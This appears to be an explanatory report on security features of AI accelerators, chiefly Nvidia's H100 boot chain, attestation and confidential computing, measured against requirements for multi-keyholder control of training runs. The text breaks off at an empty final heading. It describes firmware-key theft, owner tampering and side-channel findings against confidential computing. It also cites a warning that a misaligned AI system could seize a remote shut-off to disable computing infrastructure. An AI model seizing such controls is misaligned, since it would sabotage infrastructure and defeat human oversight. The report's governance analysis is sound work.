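# Security features in current AI accelerators and how far they are from multi-party control

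## What several keyholders would need a chip to do

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU. Developers train large models on clusters of thousands of them. Accelerators on sale today check their own low-level software when they start, hold a secret unique to each chip, can send a distant party a signed report of their state, and can keep a customer's data hidden from the company that runs the machine. Manufacturers added these security features mostly for commercial reasons, but researchers and legislators have since asked whether they could help control what people do with the chips after sale. The most demanding form of that idea is multi-keyholder authorization, in which a chip or cluster does certain work only when a set number of independent parties, the keyholders, have approved it cryptographically.

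Suppose a company owns a cluster of 20,000 accelerators and may start a large training run on it only if at least two of three outside parties approve: a government regulator, an auditing firm and an international body. The company's engineers send all three a description of a planned run. The regulator and the auditor approve it, so the chips begin work even though the international body has not answered. If only the auditor had approved, the chips would not have started the run, even if the engineers had entered the same command.

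Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described a shared "start switch" of this kind. They proposed changing the software and hardware of AI chips so that a chip processes a workload only once every party has signed it. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only when several authorized people act together. They called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, partly because it gives great power to every party with a veto. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still rated it speculative and reported that no prototype existed. Ansari's open questions include who manages the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

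An unresponsive signatory is one reason to require two approvals out of three instead of all three. If a rule requires $t$ approvals from $n$ keyholders, work can continue with $n-t$ of them absent, a thief needs to steal $t$ keys, and $n-t+1$ refusals block a job. One lost key permanently stops the cluster under a three-of-three rule, while one stolen key is enough to open it under a one-of-three rule. A two-of-three rule tolerates the loss or theft of one key, but one keyholder with serious objections cannot stop a run.

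### One chip, from power-on to permission

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. So the company can send the keyholders the hash of its training program and settings, and any later edit to the program changes the hash.

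A digital signature ties a message to a key. The auditor generates a pair of numbers: a private key, which stays in the auditor's safe, and a public key, which anyone may have. With the private key the auditor computes a signature on a message (in practice on its hash). Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits, and nobody without the private key can produce one that does. In the example the message is a permit, $m$, which contains the hash of the job, and the chip's test is

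$$V(pk_1, m, s_1) + V(pk_2, m, s_2) + V(pk_3, m, s_3) \ge 2$$

where $pk_i$ is the public key of keyholder $i$, $s_i$ is that keyholder's signature on the permit, and $V$ equals 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not. This costs the chip almost nothing. The people have the harder job, because a hash identifies a training run without describing it. The keyholders must learn enough about the run to judge it, and the company will regard some of those details as trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without disclosing the data behind it, might narrow the problem, though they leave this to further research.

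The natural place for the test is the firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip's own control processors. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an accelerator usually has several components with their own firmware. The two-of-three rule might be a small piece of this code, so anyone able to replace the firmware could delete the rule.

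Secure boot is the usual defence. When the chip powers on, it first runs the root of trust, a small program that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the silicon. Nothing checks this program, so everyone has to rely on the fact that nobody can change it. It loads the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the manufacturer's signature on it is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way. Many chips also have rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and rejects older releases, so that an owner cannot return to a version with a known flaw.

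The manufacturer signs the chip's firmware, so it can override the three keyholders. If it signs a new release that lacks the two-of-three test, every chip will accept it and the keyholders' votes will have no effect. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for a design in which the chip accepts a change of rules only when enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorized it. They add that an update could also change who must approve later updates, which makes the first set of stakeholders an important choice.

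Measured boot can run alongside secure boot, and it keeps a record. Before a stage of firmware runs, the stage before it computes its hash and adds that hash to a protected register. Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design*, the documentation of an open-source firmware for Arm processors, describes the only operation that can change the register:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, h)$$

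Here $H$ is the hash function, $h$ is the new measurement, and the bars mean that the chip joins the two strings before hashing them. Later code can add to the record but cannot remove anything from it. The record also covers important settings, including debug settings and the counters that show whether the firmware is up to date. Measured boot does not stop a chip with altered firmware from starting, but it does record the altered firmware's hash.

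A remote auditor can rely on the record only if they know which chip it came from. Each chip therefore holds a device identity key, which is a private key unique to that chip, and the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip can generate the private key internally, so that no copy need ever exist elsewhere. If the factory instead generates the key and copies it in, the factory could impersonate the chip while it holds the key.

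Attestation combines these pieces. The auditor's server sends the chip a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The chip signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns the result. The server checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the body that develops internet standards, distinguish the verifier, which judges the report, from the relying party, which decides what to do about it. They also note that the nonce shows the chip signed after the server's request, but the measurements may date from a start-up weeks earlier. The chip's state may also change a moment after it signs.

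The remaining part is the trusted execution environment, or TEE, an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Ansari's definition includes the hardware owner among those shut out. If the company in the example rents some of its chips to a hospital, the hospital can process patient records inside a TEE without showing them to the company, which the industry sells as confidential computing. The keyholders' two-of-three test could also run in a TEE, away from the people who administer the machine.

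### Proving and refusing

Discussions of chip security often conflate verification, which means proving something about a chip to somebody else, with enforcement, which means preventing the chip from working. Suppose the company loads firmware without the two-of-three test onto chips that have measured boot and attestation but no secure boot. The chips start and the training run begins. When the auditor's server requests a report, each chip returns an accurate one, with hashes that do not match the approved list. Verification has worked as designed, but the run continues. Any consequence has to come from outside the chip, through a regulator, a court or a contract.

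Enforcement alone is not enough. Even if the lock is well designed, a keyholder abroad cannot tell whether all 20,000 chips have it, or whether it still works as the designers described.

Verification and enforcement can be combined. Petrie and Aarne sketch firmware that periodically needs a fresh authorization, which the issuer grants only after auditors have received evidence that earlier use followed the rules. A party can also use verification for limited enforcement by withholding something a job needs. In one use case from Birkholz and colleagues, a developer releases the decryption key for its AI model only to a device whose report passes inspection. This gives the developer control over that model, but the device can still run everything else.

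Verification and enforcement both have drawbacks. The chips keep working if verification fails, though somebody lacks information, whereas a failure of enforcement stops legitimate work. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious actors, or even a misaligned AI system, could seize a remote shut-off and use it to disable computing infrastructure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that a scheme requiring data only for voluntary verification gives a regulator less power than one with remote monitoring or control. A two-of-three start rule is clearly a form of enforcement, so its advocates have to answer objections about both disruption and regulatory power.

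### Whose interests a feature serves

Four parties have a stake in a chip even without an outside keyholder. The manufacturer designs the chip and signs its firmware, the owner possesses it, the operator runs the machine it sits in, and the tenant rents computing time on it. One firm may be owner, operator and tenant, as when a company trains its own models on its own machines. In other cases, an investor may own the chips while a cloud provider operates them and a start-up rents them.

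The same mechanism can protect different people. The word "trusted" in names such as "trusted boot" doesn't specify who is doing the trusting. Secure boot preserves the manufacturer's control over the firmware, and it also protects the operator and the next tenant against a tenant who tries to leave malicious code in the chip. A TEE protects the tenant against the operator. Attestation can protect a seller against its customer, whom Birkholz and colleagues name as a possible attacker in the case of the encrypted model. Measured boot suits an owner who wants to know that a machine started as expected, but it gives a tenant much less. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux*, an article on opensource.com, points out that a cloud customer has to trust the provider both to measure correctly and to have built something trustworthy.

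An outside keyholder, such as a regulator, usually wants to constrain the chip's owner, so it gains little from a feature that the owner can switch off. Making a privacy feature optional does little harm to tenants, who can rent from a provider that switches it on.

### The six requirements

For the three parties to decide jointly whether the company's chips may run, each chip would have to meet six requirements.

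| Requirement | What the chip must do | Why the keyholders need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Prove which chip it is | Otherwise one compliant chip could answer for a thousand others |
| Proof of state | Prove its firmware and settings | Otherwise nobody outside knows whether the two-of-three test is present |
| Refusal | Not do the work without valid permission | Otherwise the keyholders can only object afterwards |
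| Several signatories | Check the permission against the keys of several parties | Otherwise whoever holds the single key decides alone |
| Expiry | Treat a permission as void after a set limit, and never accept it twice | Otherwise one approval lasts for ever |
| Resistance to the owner | Keep the check working while the owner has physical possession | Otherwise the party under the rule can remove it |

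These requirements apply to single chips, but the rule in the example applies to a large job, and each chip has data only on its own share of a training run. Therefore, either every chip needs a permit for everything it does, or the chips must exchange authenticated messages that let each one determine how many are working together. Requiring permits for everything would be simpler to build but far more intrusive.

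A system can appear to require several signatories while leaving one party in control. If three keyholders send their approvals to a server, and the server sends the chip a single signed go-ahead, the chip checks only the server's key, and whoever controls the server can overrule all three. A threshold signature avoids this. The chip still checks one public key, but the matching private key exists only as shares, and two of the three keyholders must cooperate to sign.

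To enforce a permit's expiry, the chip must prevent reuse and limit how long a job can run. Preventing reuse is easier. The chip generates a nonce, the keyholders include it in the permit they sign, and the chip rejects any permit with an old nonce. But a single-use permit could still start a job that runs for a year. To stop that job after thirty days, the chip needs a clock that the owner cannot set back. Birkholz and colleagues observe that many TEEs lack one because the only available clock is outside the protected area. The chip can instead count operations and stop at a set limit.

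Keyholders differ most from ordinary customers in needing the chip to be secure against its owner. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and that in many cases the owner must not be able to extract its keys. Anyone who holds an extracted identity key can sign any report, so the chip's reports no longer prove its identity or its state. Protection ranges from ordinary software isolation to specialized hardware that resists direct interference with the chip.

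How much protection a chip needs depends on what the keyholders want from it. Ansari argues that chips for AI governance should aim at tamper evidence, so that inspectors can see when somebody has interfered, and compares this with the way international inspectors safeguard nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is sufficient for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. For promises about future use, they also want the enclosure around the chip to disable it permanently before an attacker gets past the check. The two-of-three rule is a promise about future use, so this stricter standard is the relevant one. With tamper evidence alone, an owner who no longer cared about being caught could break the seals and run the job.

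## Nvidia's boot chain, device keys and attestation

Nvidia sells most of the accelerators used to train large AI models. Its H100, a data-centre GPU that went on sale in 2022, has secure boot, measured boot, a device identity key and attestation. Nvidia developed these features over several generations, and it still controls the signing keys, certificates and reference values they depend on.

### From Volta to Rubin

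Nvidia's V100 (Volta generation, 2017) authenticated its firmware with AES, a standard cipher, according to the company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). This let the chip detect corrupted or altered firmware when it started. AES uses the same secret key to prepare a file and to check it, so a chip that relies on AES alone must contain the manufacturer's secret key. Anyone who extracted that key could, in principle, prepare firmware that the chip would accept. Digital signatures don't have this weakness, because the chip needs only a public key.

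Nvidia began encrypting its firmware with the T4, a Turing-generation GPU (2018), to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws. In the Ampere generation (2020), it added a separate microcontroller beside the GPU that checks whether a firmware release is still valid, which lets the company revoke releases. According to an Nvidia developer post, these two generations also added countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power supply or clock at the right moment to make it skip a check.

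With Hopper, the generation of the H100, Nvidia put a root of trust on the GPU die and introduced measured boot. It also simplified the start-up. According to *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a guide for driver developers in the Linux kernel documentation, Ampere and earlier GPUs use small processors called Falcon cores, whose code runs at one of three security levels. The hardware checks the signature on the most trusted code, which then checks and loads the rest. On Ampere, the driver (the host software that controls the GPU) had to manage this process in several stages on two processors, whereas on Hopper it sends a single message to a dedicated security processor.

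Blackwell followed in 2024 and mainly changed how data is protected after start-up. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes encrypted links between GPUs and a faster way to encrypt traffic between the host processor and the GPU. Secure boot still accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. For Rubin, which followed in 2026, Nvidia has advertised another data protection feature, confidential computing across a whole rack of processors and GPUs.

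### How an H100 starts

The sequence on an H100 has six steps.

1. Some boards carry an external root of trust, a controller made by Microchip, and on these boards it starts first. It controls the flash memory that stores the board's firmware, and it checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU.
2. The FSP runs its own boot code from read-only memory, independently of the host computer. This code also checks the FSP's firmware, so a board with an external root of trust checks it twice.
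3. The driver places two further pieces of firmware in the host's ordinary memory: a small loader and the much larger resource manager, which initializes the GPU and manages its resources. It then sends the FSP the address of the loader, together with a hash, a public key and a 3,072-bit signature.
4. The FSP copies the loader and checks its signature. It starts the loader only if the signature is valid.
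5. The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, checks it in turn, and starts it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), the GPU's control processor.
6. The GSP starts SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and checks data arriving at the GPU in confidential computing mode.

The evidence for these steps varies in quality. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes steps 2 to 5 to explain an open-source driver, so readers can check its account of the driver's part against the code. Steps 1 and 6 rest mostly on an answer in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) attributes that answer to an Nvidia engineer. These researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, logged the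 exchanges between Nvidia's software and an H100 and compared them with the company's patents. They could observe the driver starting the GSP but not the GSP's hand-off to SEC2, which happens inside the chip.

Nvidia has not filled this gap. When a user asked in the forum thread *About CE and SEC2* how SEC2 and the GPU's copy engine work together, a reply called them internal names and said, "Unfortunately, we do not document these further."

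Sources disagree about how Blackwell starts the GSP. The Linux kernel documentation describes the same start-up for Hopper and Blackwell, in which SEC2 plays no part in loading the GSP's firmware. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's driver code that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can also start the GSP. They argue that it makes no difference to security which of Nvidia's trusted processors does a given task. That is reasonable for a customer who already trusts Nvidia. But an auditor who had to confirm that a two-of-three test runs before any work begins would need to know which processor runs the test and what could bypass it.

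In step 3, the driver sends the public key in the same message as the signature. Anyone could generate their own key and a signature that matches it, so the check is useful only if the FSP can recognize Nvidia's key. Chips usually do this by comparing the key's hash with a value fixed in the silicon, but the Linux documentation does not describe this part.

### The identity key and its certificates

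At the factory, Nvidia burns a private identity key into each H100's fuses, tiny elements that can be set only once. Nertney writes that Nvidia keeps the public key and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. This implies that copies exist briefly outside the chip, and outsiders have to trust Nvidia that none survive.

The H100 does not sign its attestation reports with this key directly. At each full reset it derives an attestation key, which Gu and colleagues describe as a mixture of the chip's fused secret and measurements of particular firmware. In simplified form,

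$$k = F(s, h)$$

where $s$ is the fused secret, $h$ is the firmware measurement, and $F$ is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The same chip with the same firmware always derives the same $k$. If the measured firmware changes, $k$ changes too, so someone who steals the attestation key through a flaw in one release does not automatically have the key that the chip will derive after a repair. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

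A verifier follows five certificates from the report back to Nvidia. The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The device identity certificate identifies the individual GPU and is signed by an Nvidia authority that provisions devices. The next three are the provisioner certificate, the model certificate and Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy.

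It is unclear which processor signs the report. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia named the FSP in a talk but SEC2 in its patents. According to the forum answer, it is a separate partition of the GSP. In all three accounts, the signature comes from inside the GPU. The certificates therefore give a keyholder good evidence that some genuine H100 signed a report, but they do not show that this H100 is the one doing the customer's work. This gap matters in the attacks on host processors.

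### What the report contains

An H100's report has 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Another block gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier uses these versions to download two reference files, which Nvidia calls reference integrity manifests, and checks each file's own signature and certificate chain.

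The comparison itself is simple. If $m_i$ is the measurement in record $i$ and $G_i$ is the set of values that the reference files allow for it, the GPU passes only if

$$m_i \in G_i$$

for every record that the reference files cover. Gu and colleagues explain that one mismatch is enough for the verifier to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for confidential work.

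The 64 records cannot describe the whole chip, because its registers and memory hold too much changing data for anyone to publish a reference value for every possible state. Nvidia instead measures selected settings that matter for security. Some records log events or user choices, which have no single correct value, so the user has to judge them.

Nvidia publishes the reference values for releases of its driver and VBIOS, so none of them covers the customer's own program. In the example of the 20,000-chip cluster, a report could show the auditor that a GPU runs approved firmware, but it would not contain the hash of the training job the auditor had approved. Evidence about the job would have to come from the host processor, which has its own attestation system, or from firmware that Nvidia has not written.

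A verifier can run on the customer's machine or remotely. In the remote version Nertney describes, software on the customer's side generates a nonce of at least 128 bits, the GPU includes it in the signed evidence, and the software sends the evidence to Nvidia's server. The server checks the nonce, certificates, signature and measurements, then returns a signed token with an expiry time. The customer checks the token and applies their own policy.

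The server can apply a policy that accepts known mismatches, so keyholders who wanted to rely on its tokens would have to know which policy produced them. The server also rejects a nonce that it has already processed for the same GPU, but in the 2023 design each server instance stored only the nonces it had processed itself, and only for 24 hours. Keyholders would therefore do better to generate the nonces themselves.

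### The services Nvidia runs

Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes three online services that support this process. One hosts the reference files, another reports whether a certificate is still valid, and the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service does the complete verification. Nvidia announced that all three would require an account and an access key from 15 August 2025, citing reliability and security.

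Running the verifier locally removes only part of the dependence on Nvidia. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can verify Nvidia GPUs with a local component, but Intel acknowledges that this component still gets its reference files and certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers a product for isolated networks that stores this information on the customer's premises, under an agreement with Nvidia. Stored information goes out of date, so an isolated verifier may keep accepting a certificate that Nvidia has revoked.

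To provide the service that hosts reference files, Nvidia collects the customer's IP address and the certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. This data might interest a regulator looking for missing chips, but it also gives one American company a record of who attests which GPU. A foreign government operating these GPUs may not accept that.

The company could use its position in several ways:

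- It could revoke a certificate. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users who find a revoked certificate in a GPU's chain stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement.
- It could withhold reference files or access to the services, which would leave a verifier unable to judge new firmware.
- It could sign a reference file for firmware that does something the keyholders never agreed to, and every verifier that relied on Nvidia would approve it.

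Revocation causes a verifier to reject a GPU, but the GPU keeps running. A cloud provider that sells confidential computing would lose business if its GPUs were rejected. However, an owner who trains its own models can leave confidential computing mode off and never request an attestation report.

Keyholders could protect themselves against a bad reference file by keeping their own list of approved hashes and rejecting new firmware until they had examined it, even if Nvidia had endorsed it. But a hash only identifies which release a chip runs, and Nvidia's GPU firmware is closed. The encryption that has hindered attackers since the Turing generation also hinders independent auditors. To examine the firmware, the keyholders would need access to the source code and a way to confirm that the signed file came from it.

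### Firmware signing as a power

Nertney states that Nvidia writes and signs all firmware that runs on the GPU. A regulator, cloud provider or group of keyholders therefore cannot get a permission check into an H100's firmware unless they persuade or compel Nvidia to add it.

Nvidia could probably distribute such a check quickly. According to Gu and colleagues, it usually bundles the GSP's firmware with its driver releases, so the check could be part of an ordinary driver update. But owners of chips already in use could refuse the update and keep running older firmware with a valid Nvidia signature. Rollback protection only helps after an owner has upgraded. For example, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia does not support downgrading the firmware for its eight-GPU Hopper systems from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. This doesn't affect an owner who never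 installs 1.8.0 or later. Nvidia could make new chips reject any firmware without the check from the day they leave the factory.

The same power can remove the check. Suppose a thief steals Nvidia's firmware signing key and sells access to it to the company that owns the 20,000 chips. The company could then delete the two-of-three test from the firmware, sign the modified version and start the cluster, because secure boot would accept the signature. Measured boot may still expose the change if code that the thief cannot alter measures the firmware before it runs, but it would not stop the run.

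Compulsion could be worse than theft, because a government with authority over Nvidia could order it to sign both firmware without the test and a matching reference file. The chips would start, their attestation reports would pass, and the keyholders would have no technical sign of the change unless they kept their own list of hashes.

Revoking individual firmware releases does little against a stolen signing key, since the thief can sign new ones. The chips would have to stop accepting the key. Nertney mentions revoking firmware but not a way to replace the signing key in chips already sold.

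One remedy would need no new hardware, because the FSP checks RSA signatures and RSA allows threshold signing. Nvidia could give shares of its private key to the keyholders and use its own share for each release, which would go some way towards the shared control over updates that Petrie and Aarne want. Everyone would still have to trust that Nvidia had destroyed the original key, and chips that allow older firmware would continue to accept versions Nvidia had signed alone. Nvidia would also have to wait for the other keyholders before it could fix an urgent flaw.

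### What the intruders took in 2022

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus\$ broke into Nvidia's network. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information. The group claimed to have about a terabyte of data, including source code and documents about firmware.

The leaked material included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them under its compatibility rules for old drivers, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. People sometimes call this the theft of "Nvidia's signing keys", which confuses keys that have different purposes.

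| Key | Who checks its signatures | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver code-signing key | Windows, on the host computer | Make malicious software look like Nvidia's |
| GPU firmware signing key | The GPU, when it starts | Run altered firmware on any chip that accepts the key |
| Certificate authority key | The verifier | Certify a fake GPU as genuine |
| Reference-file signing key | The verifier | Have altered firmware pass as approved |

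No public evidence shows that Lapsus\$ obtained the GPU firmware key or either of the keys attestation depends on. The leaked certificates did not let anyone replace a GPU's firmware. Stolen source code can still help an attacker find flaws in the firmware, which would weaken the protection Nvidia gained by encrypting it. The intrusion is therefore evidence about how well Nvidia protects secrets in general, but only indirect evidence about the risk to the firmware key, because companies often keep such keys in separate hardware.

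### The H100 against the six requirements

Resistance to the owner is the hardest requirement to score. Secure boot prevents owners from loading their own firmware, and the identity key is in the silicon. But Nvidia designed attestation and confidential computing to protect a customer from the machine's operator, and Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from those the features should withstand. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, which they say would probably destroy the chip. An owner with 20,000 GPUs could sacrifice a few this way. Extracting a chip's identity key would compromise that chip's attestation reports but would not remove a permission check from other chips.

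| Requirement | H100 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Mostly met | Each chip has a unique fused key and a certificate from Nvidia |
| Proof of state | Partly met | Reports cover firmware and settings but not the training job, and the reference values come from Nvidia |
| Refusal | Not met | The chip rejects firmware without a valid signature but needs no permission to run a job |
| Several signatories | Not met | Nvidia alone signs the firmware |
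| Expiry | Not met | Attestation tokens expire, but the GPU does not need a valid token to keep working |
| Resistance to the owner | Partly met | Strong against software, with no promise against sophisticated physical attacks |

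## Confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs

Confidential computing mode, which Nvidia introduced with the H100, optionally extends the host processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) to the GPU. When the hospital rents one of the company's 20,000 accelerators, its software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host processor encrypts. Turning the mode on brings the GPU into that protected area. The GPU cannot provide this protection without a compatible host processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur list Intel processors with TDX and AMD processors with SEV, which are the two manufacturers' technologies for confidential virtual machines.

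### How the mode works on an H100

The host's administrator turns the mode on with an Nvidia tool, resets the GPU for the change to take effect, and then assigns the GPU to the hospital's virtual machine. Nvidia's driver runs inside that virtual machine, where the host is not supposed to be able to read or alter it.

The driver and the GPU now need a shared secret, but their messages cross PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, and the operator can listen in. They use a Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The driver picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$, where $g$ is a public value. The GPU's control processor, the GSP, picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b$. Both sides can then compute

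$$K = (g^b)^a = (g^a)^b$$

An eavesdropper sees $g^a$ and $g^b$, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate $K$ from them. The certificates and the attestation report give the driver evidence that a genuine GPU is at the other end, which the exchange alone does not. In Nvidia's procedure, the hospital's programs run only after attestation has succeeded.

From this master secret the two sides derive the session keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on an H100: six for the GSP, six for the security processor SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. Most protect traffic in one direction only. The GPU encrypts with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces a tag for detecting changes. For the $i$-th message $m_i$ under a key $k$, the sender computes

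$$(c_i, t_i) = \text{Enc}(k, i, m_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the encrypted message and $t_i$ is the tag. The receiver keeps its own count of messages. If an attacker records a message and sends it again later, the receiver decrypts it with a newer value of $i$, the tag doesn't match, and the transfer fails.

Most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has used this region, the hardware blocks that engine from all memory outside the region, so a program cannot leak data by writing it where the host can read it. Data leaves the region through a copy engine, which encrypts it first.

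In confidential computing mode, a firewall blocks the host's access to the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers, which an administrator can normally read and change through address windows on the PCIe connection. The mode also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal how a program behaves, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health.

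The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's memory either, so they exchange data through staging buffers, which Nvidia calls bounce buffers, in ordinary memory that the host can access. The driver encrypts a batch of data inside the virtual machine and places it in a buffer. A copy engine fetches the batch, checks and decrypts it, and writes it into the protected region. Results return by the reverse process. When the hospital has finished, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access it again.

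The data inside the protected region is not encrypted, at least on the H100. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be in plaintext in memory while the GPU works on them. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the connection between them.

### What Nvidia encrypts on each generation

Large models need several GPUs that constantly exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The first software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. Nvidia later added a setting called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. According to Nvidia's release notes (2025), this setting encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not between the GPUs themselves. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia left the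 GPU links unencrypted to preserve performance. Anyone who can tap those links could read or alter the data the GPUs exchange.

Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, but software support came later than the hardware. The August 2025 release notes still limited confidential computing on the B200 to one GPU per virtual machine. By July 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* stated that the B200 and B300 supported it across up to eight GPUs.

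Blackwell's other planned improvement is direct encrypted access over PCIe. Under a standard called TDISP, the GPU proves its identity and then reads and writes the virtual machine's memory itself, while the hardware at both ends encrypts the connection. Data then no longer has to be copied through a staging buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as an available alternative in one place and a future one in another. The processor, GPU, firmware, drivers and any switch between the processor and GPU must all support it. Linux gained its first support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more to follow. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (June 2026), Asad and Grunseid still described the necessary support as not yet shipping on the system they tested.

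Nvidia advertises the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, as a single security domain that includes the connections between the chips. The trade publication VentureBeat describes every bus in the rack as encrypted. But the company's 20,000 accelerators would fill about 280 such racks, and a training run across all of them would have to send data between racks.

| Configuration | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | GPU memory |
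|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Does not apply | Plaintext behind access controls |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Not encrypted | Plaintext behind access controls |
| Blackwell B200 and B300, up to eight GPUs | Encrypted, through staging buffers for now | Encrypted | Nvidia's release notes mention no encryption |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, one GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Does not apply | Encrypted |
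| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | "Protected", according to Nvidia |

The memory column is the least certain. Asad and Grunseid write that the mode keeps data encrypted in GPU memory on the B200, but they measured speed and assumed the security guarantee holds. The 2025 release notes describe memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is outside the GPU package and therefore easier to reach.

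### The IBM and Ohio State experiments

A study by Gu and colleagues, released in July 2025 and presented at the machine learning systems conference MLSys in 2026, is the most detailed independent examination of the mode. Their server had two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s but did not support the mode across several GPUs, so they assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They repeated the work with two versions of Nvidia's driver, modifying its open-source parts to log what passed through them. For CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software for running programs on GPUs, they replaced the encryption library it calls with their own version and recorded which keys CUDA used.

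To test the firewall, researchers wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the whole 16-megabyte window onto the GPU's registers in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error, but 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, still returned a value.

The firewall hides nearly everything, and an attacker who reads a zero cannot tell a protected register from an unused address. Some registers have to stay visible so that the host can manage the GPU. Nvidia does not publish what its registers do, so the researchers could not say whether any of the 1,042 was dangerous, and they asked the company to explain them. Their program only read the registers, so it did not test which of them a hostile host could change.

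They then followed the data between the virtual machine and the GPU and found six separate paths.

| Path | What it carries | What a hostile host could learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's requests and the GPU's replies | Contents encrypted, but headers and queue positions in plaintext |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of data | Contents encrypted, but the timing gives away large transfers |
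| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Contents encrypted, but a visible pointer shows when a fault occurs |
| Unified virtual memory | Pages that move between host and GPU memory | Mostly protected, but the queue that sets up the other channels is in plaintext |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed memory | Commands signed but readable, and completion signals unprotected |
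| CUDA | Model weights, data and programs | Unknown |

The plaintext metadata on the first path was the most serious finding. The driver and the GSP exchange commands through a queue in shared memory. They encrypt each command, but not the header with its sequence number and length, or the pointers that mark the next command. Someone who controls the host could follow the GPU's activity and guess some types of command. By changing the pointers, they might also make the system skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they could not write new ones without the key. The researchers recommended that Nvidia encrypt the metadata too.

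The timing finding comes from 4,394 transfers logged over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. On the fourth and fifth paths, signatures prevent a hostile host from altering the commands. The host could still interfere with the signal to the driver that an erasure has finished, because SEC2 can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt its replies.

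None of these findings lets an operator read a tenant's data directly. The researchers reported them to Nvidia and concluded that the mode protects most bulk transfers but leaves side information exposed. However, they could not observe how CUDA, the path that matters most to tenants, handles data. They saw it request the right kinds of keys and inferred the rest. A hospital using the mode would therefore have to trust Nvidia to protect the path that carries its patient records.

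### What the mode costs

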